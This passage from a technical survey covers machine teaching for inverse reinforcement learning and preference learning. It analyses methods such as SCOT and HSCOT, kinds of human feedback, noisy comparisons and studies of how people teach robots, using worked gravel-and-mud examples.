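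Normalising means assuming that the person wants something. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains why the learner needs this assumption. A completely indifferent person may happen to behave exactly like someone with a goal, so an algorithm that always recognised indifference would sometimes mistake a real goal for indifference.

### Choosing the demonstrations

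Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which they first posted in 2018, look for the fewest demonstrations that leave only the weights in the behavioural equivalence class. Their example is a grid with two rows of three cells. The goal is in the top left corner, and the cell next to it, in the middle of the top row, is grey. All the others are white. Starting from the top right corner, the person avoids the grey cell by walking along the bottom row. As at the first fork, this replaces one bad step with three ordinary ones, but with a discount factor of 0.9 the learner can conclude only that

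grey cost ≥ (1 + 0.9² + 0.9³) × white cost = 2.539 × white cost.

The factor is below 3 because the detour postpones some of the costs. If the walk starts in the middle of the bottom row, both routes to the goal take two steps, so avoiding the grey cell shows only that it costs at least as much as a white one.

Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), starts from the true weights. The teacher plans once to find the optimal policy, computes its feature counts, and writes down an inequality for each alternative action in each state. On a 9-by-9 grid with four directions, this gives up to 243 inequalities, many of them redundant.

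To test whether an inequality is redundant, the teacher leaves it out and checks whether any weights that satisfy the others would break it. *Linear programming*, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints, can do this check quickly. In the mud example, with g fixed at 1, the teacher drops m ≥ 2 because m still has to be at least 3. Leaving out m ≥ 3 would allow m to fall to 2, so that inequality stays.

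The teacher then follows the optimal policy from every possible starting point and notes which of the remaining inequalities each walk implies. Choosing the fewest walks that together imply all of them is a set cover problem. SCOT solves it greedily, always adding the walk that implies the most inequalities not yet covered. In the mud example it picks two demonstrations, or one if a single walk passes both useful forks.

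SCOT can choose demonstrations without running the learner's algorithm, whereas testing every possible set of demonstrations would require solving an inverse reinforcement learning problem for each set.

Brown and Niekum justify their goal with a proposition that any reward in the behavioural equivalence class gives zero regret, unless it is the same in every state. The proposition also needs an exception for ties. If the robot settles on a ratio of exactly 3, it is indifferent at the first fork and may take the mud, for a penalty of 4 instead of 3. Such ties occur only on the boundary of the class, so a learner that picks its weights at random from a class with nonzero volume will almost never pick weights that produce one.

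### Measuring uncertainty by volume

Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, had used a different greedy method. Their teacher estimates the volume of weights that are still possible by drawing many random weight vectors and counting how many satisfy all the inequalities so far. It keeps adding the demonstration that reduces this volume most, until the volume falls below a chosen threshold.

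Suppose the robot in the mud example knows that both costs lie between 0 and 1. If the person takes three gravel steps instead of one mud step, one sixth (16.7%) of the possible pairs of costs remain. If the person then takes one mud step instead of five gravel steps, one fifteenth (6.7%) remain. With a threshold of 20%, the teacher would stop after the first demonstration. The robot could then believe that mud costs ten times as much as gravel and take the five gravel steps, for a regret of 1. With a threshold of 5%, the teacher would never stop, because the three forks can't reduce the share of pairs that remain any further. Brown and Niekum therefore object that someone would have to tune the threshold for every new task.

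Ties cause another problem. If one mud step and four gravel steps are equally good, the teacher may demonstrate both. The robot then infers that m = 4g, so the possible weights form a line, which has no area. This is harmless with two surfaces. But if the map also contains ice, the possible weights form a flat slice of a three-dimensional space, and the slice has no volume. The method then stops, although the robot may have learned nothing about ice.

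Brown and Niekum compared the two methods on 20 random 9-by-9 grids with eight features, using single actions as demonstrations. They removed the threshold and ran the volume method until no new demonstration reduced the volume.

| Method | Actions shown | Average regret | Wrong actions | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 random samples | 5.2 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 |
| Volume, 10 million random samples | 8.5 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
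| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 1 |
| SCOT with redundant inequalities | 66.7 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 12 |
| Random choice | 17.7 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0 |

The volume method stopped choosing demonstrations much too early, even though it ran for nearly three hours. In a separate test on smaller grids, where the teacher's policy had no ties, it still chose too few demonstrations when there were ten or more features. Removing redundant inequalities cut SCOT's demonstrations by about three quarters without noticeably worsening the results.

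Choosing demonstrations at random worked surprisingly well. With about as many demonstrated actions as SCOT, 10% of the learner's actions were wrong, but its regret was only 0.015, presumably because most of the wrong actions were nearly as good as the best ones. Random choice also did far better than the volume method, which suggests that the volume method's main fault in these grids was showing too few actions.

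Choosing demonstrations well mattered more in Cakmak and Lopes's own tests, which used two maps with three features and whole walks as demonstrations. With random starting points, it took about 16 times as many walks as with chosen ones to reach similar performance on two of the tasks, and about eight times as many on the other two. In the tasks with a single goal, one walk was enough if it started where two routes were almost equally good. In a task with two equally valuable goals, the best starting points were near the midpoint between them. That task needed more than one walk, because the learner could conclude from a single walk to one goal that the teacher was avoiding the other.

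Brown and Niekum also used SCOT as a benchmark for active learners, which choose the states in which to see a demonstration. On 100 random 10-by-10 grids, learners that requested demonstrations in the states where they were most uncertain about the best action ended up no better than learners that chose states at random. Learners that chose the states where a mistake could lose the most reward came close to SCOT. The benchmark is approximate because SCOT is greedy.

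### What the guarantee covers

Brown and Niekum state that SCOT is a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the minimum number of demonstrations. This can't be literally true, because 1 − 1/e is about 0.63, and no method can cover all the inequalities with fewer demonstrations than the minimum.

The factor applies to a different problem, in which the teacher has a fixed budget of k demonstrations and tries to cover as many inequalities as possible. Suppose the best k demonstrations cover N inequalities. At every step, at least one of these k demonstrations would close at least 1/k of the gap between N and the number covered so far, and greedy search picks one that does at least as well. After k steps, the gap is therefore at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ × N, which is less than N/e. So a greedy teacher covers at least 63% as many inequalities as the best k demonstrations would.

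The earlier set cover example with six rivals shows the difference. With a budget of two examples, greedy search rules out five of the six, more than the 75% that the formula guarantees for k = 2. But it needs three examples to rule out all six, though two would be enough. The earlier bound for greedy set cover applies when everything must be covered. For instance, if no demonstration covers more than ten inequalities, SCOT uses at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9, times the minimum number of demonstrations.

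Cakmak and Lopes apply the same factor to the right kind of problem, choosing a given number of demonstrations to remove as much volume as possible. Their printed formula uses the negative of the remaining volume. The bound can't hold for that quantity, because greedy search would have to leave less volume than the best possible set, but their argument works for the volume removed.

SCOT's guarantee has another gap when each demonstration is a single action, as in the experiment on 9-by-9 grids. Its inequalities are based on how the person would continue after that action, but the learner has to guess this. Suppose the person reaches a junction where the road to the right has three gravel steps and one mud step, and the road to the left soon forks into six gravel steps or two mud steps. The person turns left and would then take the gravel. The true penalties are 7 for the road to the right,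 6 for the gravel on the left and 8 for the mud on the left.

SCOT calculates that the left turn implies 6g ≤ 3g + m, or m ≥ 3g. The choice at the second fork implies the same inequality, so SCOT may show only the left turn. But a learner that believes mud costs 2 can also explain the left turn, because it would expect the person to take the two mud steps, at a cost of 4, instead of the road to the right, at a cost of 5. When the learner walks there itself, it turns left and takes the mud steps, at a true cost of 8 instead of 6. If the demonstration continues to the end of the walk, the learner also sees the second choice and can't make this mistake.

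The proof also assumes that the learner treats every demonstration as error-free. Many learners instead assume that people choose better routes more often but not always, for example with probabilities proportional to e^(−cost). A person who follows this rule takes three gravel steps instead of one mud step 73% of the time if mud costs 4, and 27% of the time if mud costs 2. Seeing someone take the gravel route therefore makes a mud cost of 2 only 2.7 times less plausible relative to a cost of 4, while a learner that assumes no errors would rule it out. A learner that assumes no errors gets the most information from near-ties, but those are also the choices people most often get wrong.

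Human learners may also find near-ties hard to interpret. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adapts SCOT to people who watch a simulated robot and then predict its route in new situations. People found a route harder to predict the more tightly it constrained the weights. They did better on difficult tests when the demonstrations left out irrelevant obstacles and changed only one relevant thing at a time. Adding easier demonstrations first had no strong effect.

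### A learner that sees different features

A learner can't infer the right weights for features it doesn't see. In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) study a learner that observes only some of the features, or mixtures of them, and looks for a policy that matches the teacher's feature counts as far as it can tell.

In their example, five cells in a row have rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The best policy is to go right and then move back and forth between the last two cells, which earns 0.75 per step on average. The learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell, so it can't distinguish this policy from the mirror-image policy, which goes left and earns −0.75 per step. The learner may therefore copy the mirror-image policy instead.

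The teacher can instead demonstrate a suboptimal policy that moves back and forth between the middle cell and the one to its right, earning an average reward of 0.25. The only other deterministic policy that looks the same to the learner earns −0.25, so the learner does better in the worst case than it would if the teacher behaved optimally.

Haug and colleagues measure the problem by the *teaching risk*,

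ρ = the largest value of w\* · v over all invisible changes v of length at most 1.

Here w\* is the true weights, scaled to length 1, and an invisible change is a change in feature counts that the learner can't detect. If the learner matches everything it can see, its true reward differs from the teacher's by at most ρ times the distance between their full feature counts. In the five-cell example, ρ is 1, its maximum, because the only cell the learner can recognise has a reward of zero. If the learner could also recognise the rightmost cell, ρ would fall to 0.77, and adding the leftmost cell would lower it to 0.45.

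More demonstrations can't lower this risk, but teaching the learner new features can. The teacher might point out something a person had overlooked, or install another sensor on a robot. The teacher greedily picks the available feature that lowers ρ the most. If every possible feature were available, the teacher could supply the true reward as a feature. In 100 experiments on 20-by-20 grids, the greedy choice worked clearly better than adding random features. It worked almost as well as simulating the learner with every candidate feature, which takes much longer and requires the teacher to know the learner's algorithm. The bound is often too pessimistic, and many learners did well despite a high teaching risk, especially when distant rewards counted almost as much as immediate ones.

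### A learner with preferences of its own

A learner may understand the demonstrations but be unable or unwilling to copy them. In *Learner-aware Teaching*, Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) give the example of a robot that shows a vegetarian how to cook roast chicken. The learner they model satisfies its own constraints first, then matches the teacher's feature counts as closely as those constraints allow.

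In a simplified version of their main example, collecting a star earns 1 and collecting a plus earns 0.9. The teacher therefore spends all its time on stars, but the learner avoids something near them and will spend at most 10% of its time on stars. Written as shares of time on stars and pluses, the teacher's demonstration is (1, 0). The closest pair the learner accepts is (0.1, 0), which earns 0.1, because spending time on pluses would only take it further from the demonstration. A teacher who knew about the constraint could demonstrate (0.1, 0.9), which the learner could copy exactly to earn 0.91.

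Tschiatschek and colleagues used ten random grids to test learners with softer constraints, which the learners could violate by accepting a penalty. The learners differed in how many regions of the grid they preferred to avoid.

| Learner | Reward when the teacher ignores its preferences | Reward when the teacher allows for them |
|---|---|---|
| No preferences | 7.99 | 8.00 |
| Avoids places on or next to some of the stars | 0.01 | 7.20 |
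| Avoids the most places | 0.00 | 1.30 |

If the teacher doesn't know the constraints and can't observe the learner, it generally can't do better than to ignore them. But if it can see how the learner behaves after each lesson, it can find out what the learner accepts. In one method, the teacher demonstrates the best behaviour it still thinks the learner could copy. If the learner falls short, the teacher rules out part of the range it had thought possible and tries again. Once the learner matches a demonstration to within ε, its reward is within ε of the best its constraints allow.

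In another method, the teacher starts from what the learner already does and demonstrates something slightly better. If the teacher can always find such a demonstration, the learner improves every time. Both methods did nearly as well as a teacher who knew the constraints from the start.

### Adapting to what the learner does now

Watching the learner also helps when it has no preferences of its own but learns step by step. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) studies a learner that compares each demonstration with what it would have done from the same starting point. The learner then raises the weights of features that appear more in the demonstration and lowers the weights of those that appear less. If it would have crossed one step of mud where the person took three steps on gravel, it raises its estimated penalty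 for mud and lowers its estimated penalty for gravel by three times as much (ignoring discounting).

This is a form of gradient descent, so a teacher who knows the learner's weights and learning rate can use the rule from iterative machine teaching and pick the demonstration that brings the weights closest to the target. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations then grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the allowed difference in reward. But the teacher can only use demonstrations that follow the optimal policy, so the proof assumes that one of them always moves the weights almost straight towards the target. It also assumes that the learner's reward model can represent a good enough target.

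A teacher who doesn't know how the learner works can occasionally test it by letting it act from various starting points. The teacher then demonstrates the task on which the reward the learner earns differs most from the teacher's own. Kamalaruban and colleagues tried this in a driving simulator with eight types of road. The learner could already avoid other cars and stones, so the teacher concentrated on roads with grass, pedestrians and carpool lanes, which were new to the learner. The learner improved much faster than with randomly chosen demonstrations.

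The same strategy failed when the learner couldn't represent the true reward. In another version of the simulator, driving in the carpool lane earned 1 point, but lost 5 if police were present. The learner only added up a weight for each feature, so it couldn't represent a penalty that depended on two features together. It made no progress on that road, and because its results there stayed poor, the teacher kept returning to that road and neglected the others. Overall, the learner did worse than with random demonstrations. With a reward model that allowed for combinations of features, it again learned faster from the adaptive teacher.

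## Comparisons, corrections and stops, in one environment or many

Besides demonstrating a whole walk, people can teach a robot by saying which of two walks is better, pushing the robot onto a better route, or pressing an emergency stop. Larian and colleagues describe all three in the same mathematical terms as demonstrations. They ask which kind of feedback narrows down a reward function the most, and in which environments a teacher should give it.

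### Four kinds of feedback as inequalities

Let Φ(ξ) be the discounted feature counts of a trajectory ξ, so that its total reward is w · Φ(ξ). If the person never errs, every kind of feedback shows that some trajectory ξ⁺ is at least as good as another, ξ⁻:

w · (Φ(ξ⁺) − Φ(ξ⁻)) ≥ 0.

In the gravel and mud example, the true penalties are 1 for gravel (g) and 4 for mud (m), without discounting.

| Feedback | What the person does | What the robot can conclude |
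|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | takes 3 gravel steps where 1 mud step or 6 gravel steps were also possible | m ≥ 3g and g ≥ 0 |
| Comparison | prefers a walk of 7 gravel steps to a walk of 2 mud steps | m ≥ 3.5g |
| Correction | pushes the robot off 1 mud step and onto 3 gravel steps | m ≥ 3g |
| Emergency stop | stops the robot on gravel before its last two steps, one mud and one gravel | m ≥ g |

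For the last row, Larian and colleagues assume that a stopped robot stays in place for the remaining time. It would then stand on gravel for two steps, for a penalty of 2g, whereas the penalty for the rest of its route would have been m + g.

People make mistakes, so many learners use the *Bradley–Terry model* instead, which gives the chance that a person prefers ξ⁺ as

P(ξ⁺ over ξ⁻) = exp(β w · Φ(ξ⁺)) / [exp(β w · Φ(ξ⁺)) + exp(β w · Φ(ξ⁻))].

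The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better trajectory. If Δ is the difference in reward, the formula simplifies to 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), so only the difference matters. For three gravel steps against one mud step, Δ is 1. The person picks the gravel half the time if β = 0, 73% of the time if β = 1, and 99.3% of the time if β = 5. As β grows without limit, the chance approaches 100% for any positive Δ. In that limit, a single answer rules out all weights under which the other trajectory would be better, as in the inequality. For demonstrations, Larian and colleagues use a similar formula for each action, with all the available actions in the denominator.

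### Why the ranking reverses

In a small grid with two kinds of cell, Larian and colleagues drew random sets of five queries, each set using one type of feedback, and measured how much of the space of possible weights remained. Demonstrations left the least space, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops. With unlimited feedback, the order becomes comparisons, corrections, demonstrations and stops.

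Demonstrations do well on a small budget because each one yields many inequalities. A ten-step walk on a grid with four directions gives up to 30, while the other kinds of feedback give one per query. With unlimited feedback, the important difference is which pairs of trajectories each kind can compare, not how many inequalities it gives per query. Larian and colleagues prove three propositions about this difference.

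The first concerns demonstrations, which always compare a best route with others from the same starting point and never rank two inferior routes. Suppose a walk passes two forks. One offers two gravel steps or one mud step, and the other offers five gravel steps or one mud step. The best route takes the two gravel steps and then the mud, for a penalty of 6. Demonstrating it shows that m is between 2g and 5g. The penalty is 7 for taking gravel at both forks and 8 for taking mud at both. A person who compares these two inferior routes prefers the gravel, which raises the lower limit on m from 2g to 3.5g.

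Corrections can rank inferior routes too, but according to the second proposition they cannot compare routes from different starting points. Suppose all routes from the west gate are gravel and all those from the east gate are mud. Corrections can then show only that shorter routes are better. Comparing seven gravel steps from the west with two mud steps from the east would show how the two surfaces trade off.

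The third proposition is about stops. A stop compares a trajectory only with a halted version of itself, so the resulting inequality can involve only features that occur on that trajectory. For example, stopping a robot that is walking only on gravel gives no information about the reward for mud.

Comparisons can express everything that the other three kinds of feedback can (in the case of stops, provided the robot could also have chosen to stand still). They therefore can't leave more possible weights than the others, and they leave strictly fewer if at least one comparison adds something new, as Larian and colleagues assume. These propositions follow almost directly from the definitions and don't establish how many queries are needed before comparisons leave the fewest. In the experiments, demonstrations left the fewest possible weights at every budget up to 20 queries, and comparisons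 came close only from about 15. These budgets count a demonstration and a comparison as one query each, although choosing between two walks usually takes much less effort than performing one.

The reversal also depends on actions having predictable results. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives an example in which a safe action earns 0 and a risky one has even odds of winning a prize or losing 10. Someone who never errs prefers winning to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to losing, however large the prize is. Their comparisons of outcomes therefore can't show whether the prize is above 10, which determines whether the risk is worth taking, but a single demonstration of taking the risk can. Larian and colleagues tested only environments without randomness.

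### What one environment cannot reveal

However many comparisons a teacher gives, they can cover only the trajectories that the environment allows. Let V₁ be the *span* of the feature differences between trajectories in environment 1, meaning all weighted sums of those differences, and let V₂ be the same for environment 2. Larian and colleagues prove that if V₂ contains a direction that is missing from V₁, some wrong weights are consistent with all possible feedback in environment 1 but not with some feedback in environment 2.

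Suppose the first environment has only gravel and mud, and the second also has ice, whose true penalty is 2. In the order gravel, mud, ice, the difference between three gravel steps and one mud step is (3, −1, 0). Every difference in the first environment has a zero in the third place, so the penalty for ice never affects an inequality. A robot that estimates this penalty at 10 can therefore agree with every demonstration, comparison, correction and stop there. In the second environment, when it has to choose between one ice step and three gravel steps, it takes the gravel, for a regret of 1.

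The general proof works the same way. It takes a direction u at right angles to every vector in V₁ and adds a multiple of u to the true weights. This changes no inequality from environment 1, because u · ΔΦ = 0 for every feature difference ΔΦ there. A large enough multiple reverses an inequality from environment 2. In the ice example, any ice penalty above 3 is large enough.

A second environment can also help even if it has no new types of terrain. Suppose demonstrations in the first environment have shown that m is between 3g and 5g, and the second environment offers a choice between nine gravel steps and two mud steps. The person takes the mud, for a penalty of 8 instead of 9, which shows that 2m ≤ 9g. This lowers the upper limit on the ratio of m to g from 5 to 4.5. A robot that had chosen a ratio of 4.8 after the first environment would have taken the gravel.

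The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the new difference, (9, −2), is a weighted sum of two old ones: ½ × (3, −1) + 1½ × (5, −1). The second environment adds a new trade-off between known features rather than a new direction. Such cases may be common. Larian and colleagues found that the range of remaining weights varied widely across 200 random six-cell layouts that all used the same two features.

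Earlier work had found a similar limit for demonstrators who act with some randomness. According to *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments can yield a reward that transfers to any other environment. With a single environment, the paper's guarantee covers only transfer to environments that differ slightly from it.

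### Choosing environments first, then queries

Larian and colleagues' Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT) extends SCOT, the set cover method for choosing demonstrations, to several environments. The teacher knows the true weights and how each training environment works, but not where the robot will later act. The teacher starts by listing every distinct inequality that any available feedback could produce in any training environment.

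In the first stage, the teacher repeatedly adds the environment that contributes the most uncovered inequalities, until the chosen environments could together produce the whole list. In the second stage, the teacher considers only feedback from these environments and repeatedly adds the query that covers the most remaining inequalities. This order prioritizes using few environments. If one environment could produce the whole list with twenty comparisons, and two others could together produce it with two demonstrations, the teacher would choose the single environment.

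The list leaves out duplicates, but Larian and colleagues don't mention removing inequalities that follow from others. A teacher who has shown that m ≥ 3g may therefore use another query to show that m ≥ 2g. SCOT avoids this by removing redundant inequalities first.

Larian and colleagues tested HSCOT on 6-by-6 grids and on LavaMiniGrid, a set of small mazes with lava. In the mazes, the reward depends on the distance to the goal, the number of steps, and whether the agent is touching lava or next to it. Touching lava has a weight of −8, compared with −0.05 for a step. For each domain, they generated 50 environments with the same reward weights and held out 10 for testing, then repeated the procedure with 10 random seeds. They compared HSCOT with *uniform teaching*, which spreads the same number of queries at random over the training environments.

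Robots taught with HSCOT had zero regret in the held-out grids with every kind of feedback, and almost none in the held-out mazes. Uniform teaching left substantially more regret in the grids and some in the mazes. HSCOT also covered the whole list of inequalities, while uniform teaching covered only a small fraction.

Coverage in the experiments was probably measured against only the inequalities that the kind of feedback being tested could express. By definition, the list includes the inequalities from all four kinds of feedback, and stops can't express most comparisons, yet HSCOT reached full coverage with stops alone. Measuring against a shorter list would also explain why, in one set of 50 mazes, teaching by stops left an average regret of 0.188, while the other three kinds left none.

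| Feedback | Grids: HSCOT | Grids: uniform | Mazes: HSCOT | Mazes: uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

The table shows the average number of environments in which each method gave feedback. Uniform teaching used slightly more environments than HSCOT in every case, so HSCOT's advantage can't come from teaching in more of them. The budgets also seem to have been very small. If a random query is equally likely to come from any of the 40 training environments, reaching 5.2 of them takes five or six demonstrations. In that case, HSCOT gave little more than one demonstration per environment.

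HSCOT chooses both the environments and the queries within them, and Larian and colleagues did not test either choice separately. One of their results suggests that the queries matter. Under uniform teaching in the mazes, stops worked better than comparisons, because people stop a robot just before it enters lava. Two random walks rarely differ in how much lava they touch, so better pairs of walks would have helped even in the same mazes.

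There is also evidence that the choice of environment matters. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study a learner that chooses only the environment and then watches an expert act there. It first tries each available environment, then requests demonstrations wherever they would add the most information. It learned an equally transferable reward with as little as a fifth of the demonstrations other methods needed.

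### When people make mistakes

HSCOT treats every answer as correct, and Larian and colleagues leave noisy feedback to future work. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that is almost certain in advance carries little information. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the formula. If the robot already knows that gravel costs 1 and β is 1, the information that an answer provides about the penalty for mud is

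p(1 − p) × (difference in mud steps)²,

where p is the chance that the person picks the better walk.

| Comparison | p | Information about the mud penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 gravel or 1 mud | 73% | 0.20 |
| 7 gravel or 2 mud | 73% | 0.79 |
| 20 gravel or 1 mud | almost 100% | 0.0000001 |

Near-ties are still the best comparisons for teaching, especially when the two walks have very different features, but one answer is no longer enough. To estimate the mud penalty with a standard error of 0.25, the learner needs about 80 answers to the first comparison or 20 to the second.

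Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, work out how someone who knew the true weights would divide a budget of noisy answers among the available pairs. A pair should get more answers if the learner's estimate of its reward difference is uncertain relative to the true difference. They also give two algorithms that must estimate the weights as they go. One approximates this ideal division, and if no true difference is too large, the main term in the number of answers it needs is within a constant factor of a theoretical minimum. So when a teacher can choose the pairs but not the answers, knowing the weights may help much less than it does when answers are error-free.

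With unlimited answers, mistakes can be useful. If people choose three gravel steps over one mud step exactly as often as they choose one mud step over five gravel steps, then m − 3g = 5g − m, and the ratio is exactly 4. Error-free answers would leave it anywhere between 3 and 5. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show more generally that noisy comparisons leave less ambiguity than error-free ones, because the size of a difference can be inferred from how often people err. This works only if their mistakes follow the model. Noisy comparisons would then settle the choice between nine gravel steps and two mud steps without a second environment, but they can't reveal anything about ice. Villin and colleagues also assume a noisy expert, and in their analysis, no number of demonstrations in an environment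 reveals a part of the reward that doesn't affect the expert's behaviour there.

A learner that fits a regularised Bradley–Terry model is doing logistic regression on feature differences, so Liu and Zhu's formula from earlier applies. With λ = 0.1, the teacher needs seven comparisons to teach the weights −1 and −4 exactly, if it can construct any feature difference and supply the answers. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) make the same assumption in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* and derive bounds on how many comparisons it takes to lead such a learner to a target policy.

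### When the features are wrong or overlooked

People may also overlook part of the task. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone teaching a robot to carry coffee who keeps the mug away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it comes to a person. A learner that trusted the demonstration completely would conclude that the distance to the person hardly matters. Demonstrations are efficient on a small budget because they produce many inequalities, so a single careless demonstration can produce many false ones.

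Merker and colleagues' robot looks for features that the demonstrations handled inconsistently and discards what it had inferred about them. It then asks the person to compare options that differ in those features and explains what to pay attention to. In simulations with few queries, discarding the unreliable inferences improved results by up to 30.8% over standard active preference learning. In a user study, discarding these inferences and giving the explanations each helped, and doing both worked better than either alone.

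All of this assumes that the robot already has the right list of features. Teaching the features themselves can take many more comparisons. In *The Complexity of Learning Sparse Superposed Features with Feedback*, Kumar (2025) counts the judgements of the form "A is more like B than like C" needed to teach a learner which combinations of features count as similar. With p dimensions, of which only r independent combinations matter, a teacher who can construct the examples needs on the order of r(r + 1)/2 + p − r + 1 judgements. Random examples take on the order of p(p + 1)/2 − 1. For p = 10 and r = 4, the formulas give 17 and 54.

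The reward may also not be a weighted sum of the features. Suppose mud is bad only when wet, but the robot has a single weight for mud. The person takes one dry mud step instead of two gravel steps, and later three gravel steps instead of one wet mud step. If the robot treats every answer as correct, it must infer that m ≤ 2g and m ≥ 3g. This is possible only if g is zero or negative, which would make walking on gravel harmless or even pleasant.

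### Who chooses the question

In HSCOT, a teacher who knows the weights chooses what to compare, whereas in active preference learning the learner's side chooses the pairs and people only answer. The learner's side therefore also decides what people never judge. Choosing pairs this way can greatly reduce the number of answers needed to train a language model. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) studies how a learner should choose pairs when the number of human judgements is limited. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used a reward model's uncertainty to select pairs of answers for a model with nine billion parameters. With fewer than 20,000 choices, their method matched standard training on 200,000. Another model simulated the human choices, and part of the gain came from updating the language model continuously as choices arrived.

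*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) explains that a learner that chooses its own questions learns at most one bit per yes-or-no answer on average. If the learner expects "yes" with probability q, the expected information is −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when q is one half. A teacher knows the answer in advance, so it can choose a pair that rules out much more than half of the possibilities.

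Suppose the penalty for a mud step is between 0 and 24 times the penalty for a gravel step, and the robot treats all ratios in that range as equally likely. It halves the range with each question by asking the person to compare one mud step with 12 gravel steps, then with 6, then with 3, and finally two mud steps with 9 gravel steps. After these four answers, the ratio must be between 3 and 4.5. A teacher can reach the same range with only the last two comparisons, which together provide four bits.

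The teacher's advantage was smaller with many features than in the threshold example at the start. Mirenzi and Admoni simulated rewards with 10 to 30 features and measured how closely the learner's beliefs about the weights aligned with the true ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. To reach 0.8, a learner that chose its own questions needed about 1.6 comparisons per feature, and one with a teacher needed about 0.8. In principle, the gap should widen as the required precision increases. With d features, a teacher can use d well-chosen comparisons to narrow down the direction of the weights to any precision, if the environment offers pairs that are close enough to ties. A learner that halves the possibilities with each question needs more questions for every gain in precision.

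The teacher also has to know what the learner already believes. When four simulated teachers took turns without seeing one another's lessons, they needed about 1.1 comparisons per feature, because some of their lessons repeated what the learner already knew. This fell to about 0.95 when the learner began each teacher's turn by showing a pair of trajectories that corrected the teacher's estimate of the learner's beliefs. A learner that chooses its own questions doesn't have this problem, since it knows what it believes. Mirenzi and Admoni also had 101 people teach a simulated robot to set a table, but they did not analyse the conditions in which the robot chose the questions. Their evidence that teaching takes half as many comparisons therefore comes only from simulated teachers who know the exact weights.

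## How close people come to optimal teaching

The simulated teachers in the last section know the target exactly and calculate which examples to show. People with the same knowledge often choose very different examples, even for a threshold on a line, where the best choice is the two examples on either side of it.

### Clear cases first

Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, asked 31 people to teach a humanoid robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant first arranged photos of everyday objects along a ruler, from least to most graspable, and labeled each one "graspable" or "not graspable". They then showed the robot cards and told it the labels, using as few cards as they felt necessary. The robot only followed movement with its gaze and learned nothing, but the participants didn't know that.

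Nobody started with a card near the boundary. Twenty people started with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable and five with some other object. On average they showed about eight cards, although two would have been enough. By the researchers' rough classification, 14 people alternated between the two ends of the ruler and worked inwards, 14 went along it in one direction, and three showed only graspable objects. Most participants said afterwards that they had wanted to start with clear examples.

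Khan and colleagues argue that this makes sense if the learner doesn't know which feature matters. A robot that looks at a toothbrush might also notice its colour or its shape. In their model, the learner considers d features, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and picks a rule at random from all the one-feature thresholds that fit the examples. The true threshold is at ½ on the first feature. If the teacher shows a positive example at a and a negative one at b, and pays no attention to the other features, the learner's expected error is

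[(a − ½)² + (½ − b)² + c] / [2(a − b + c)].

Here c is the total width of the intervals that could still contain thresholds on irrelevant features. After two examples, c averages (d − 1)/3 for d features, which is 3 when d is 10.

With both examples at the boundary, a and b are ½, and hardly any of the remaining rules use the right feature. The learner almost certainly picks a rule that uses an irrelevant feature, and makes errors half the time. With examples at 0 and 1, a quarter of the remaining rules use the right feature, and these are wrong 25% of the time on average, so the overall error falls to about 44%. The best positions are 0.06 and 0.94. Later examples rule out more irrelevant features, so the best positions move inwards, to about 0.18 and 0.82 for the second pair and 0.30 and 0.70 for the third.

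The model accounts for people who started at both ends, but not for the equally large group who went along the ruler in one direction. It also assumes that the teacher ignores the irrelevant features. A teacher who could find two objects that differed only in graspability would still do best with a pair at the boundary. Khan and colleagues predict that people will start at the boundary if the objects have no irrelevant features, but left that test for later.

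### Whether instructions help

Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, tested whether people teach better when someone explains the best method to them. Participants recruited online used cartoon faces with 8 or 16 features to teach conjunctions to a program. An angry face, for example, had raised outer brows and a mouth that turned down, and no other feature mattered. The smallest teaching sets had four to ten examples.

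Half of the 160 participants received no advice and were told only that whoever trained the best robot with the fewest examples would get a bonus. The other half received a list of steps for the optimal method for conjunctions described earlier, which was to show two positive faces first and then negative faces that each had exactly one relevant feature wrong.

| | No advice | Step-by-step method |
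|---|---|---|
| Taught the concept completely | 17 of 80 | 41 of 80 |
| Did so with the fewest possible examples | 1 of 80 | 17 of 80 |
| Faces the learner could classify after the minimum number of examples | 39% | 82% |

Without advice, many people changed one feature at a time. This can help a human pupil, who may not notice everything that differs between two faces. But if 14 of the 16 features don't matter, showing this one feature at a time takes 15 positive examples, when two would be enough.

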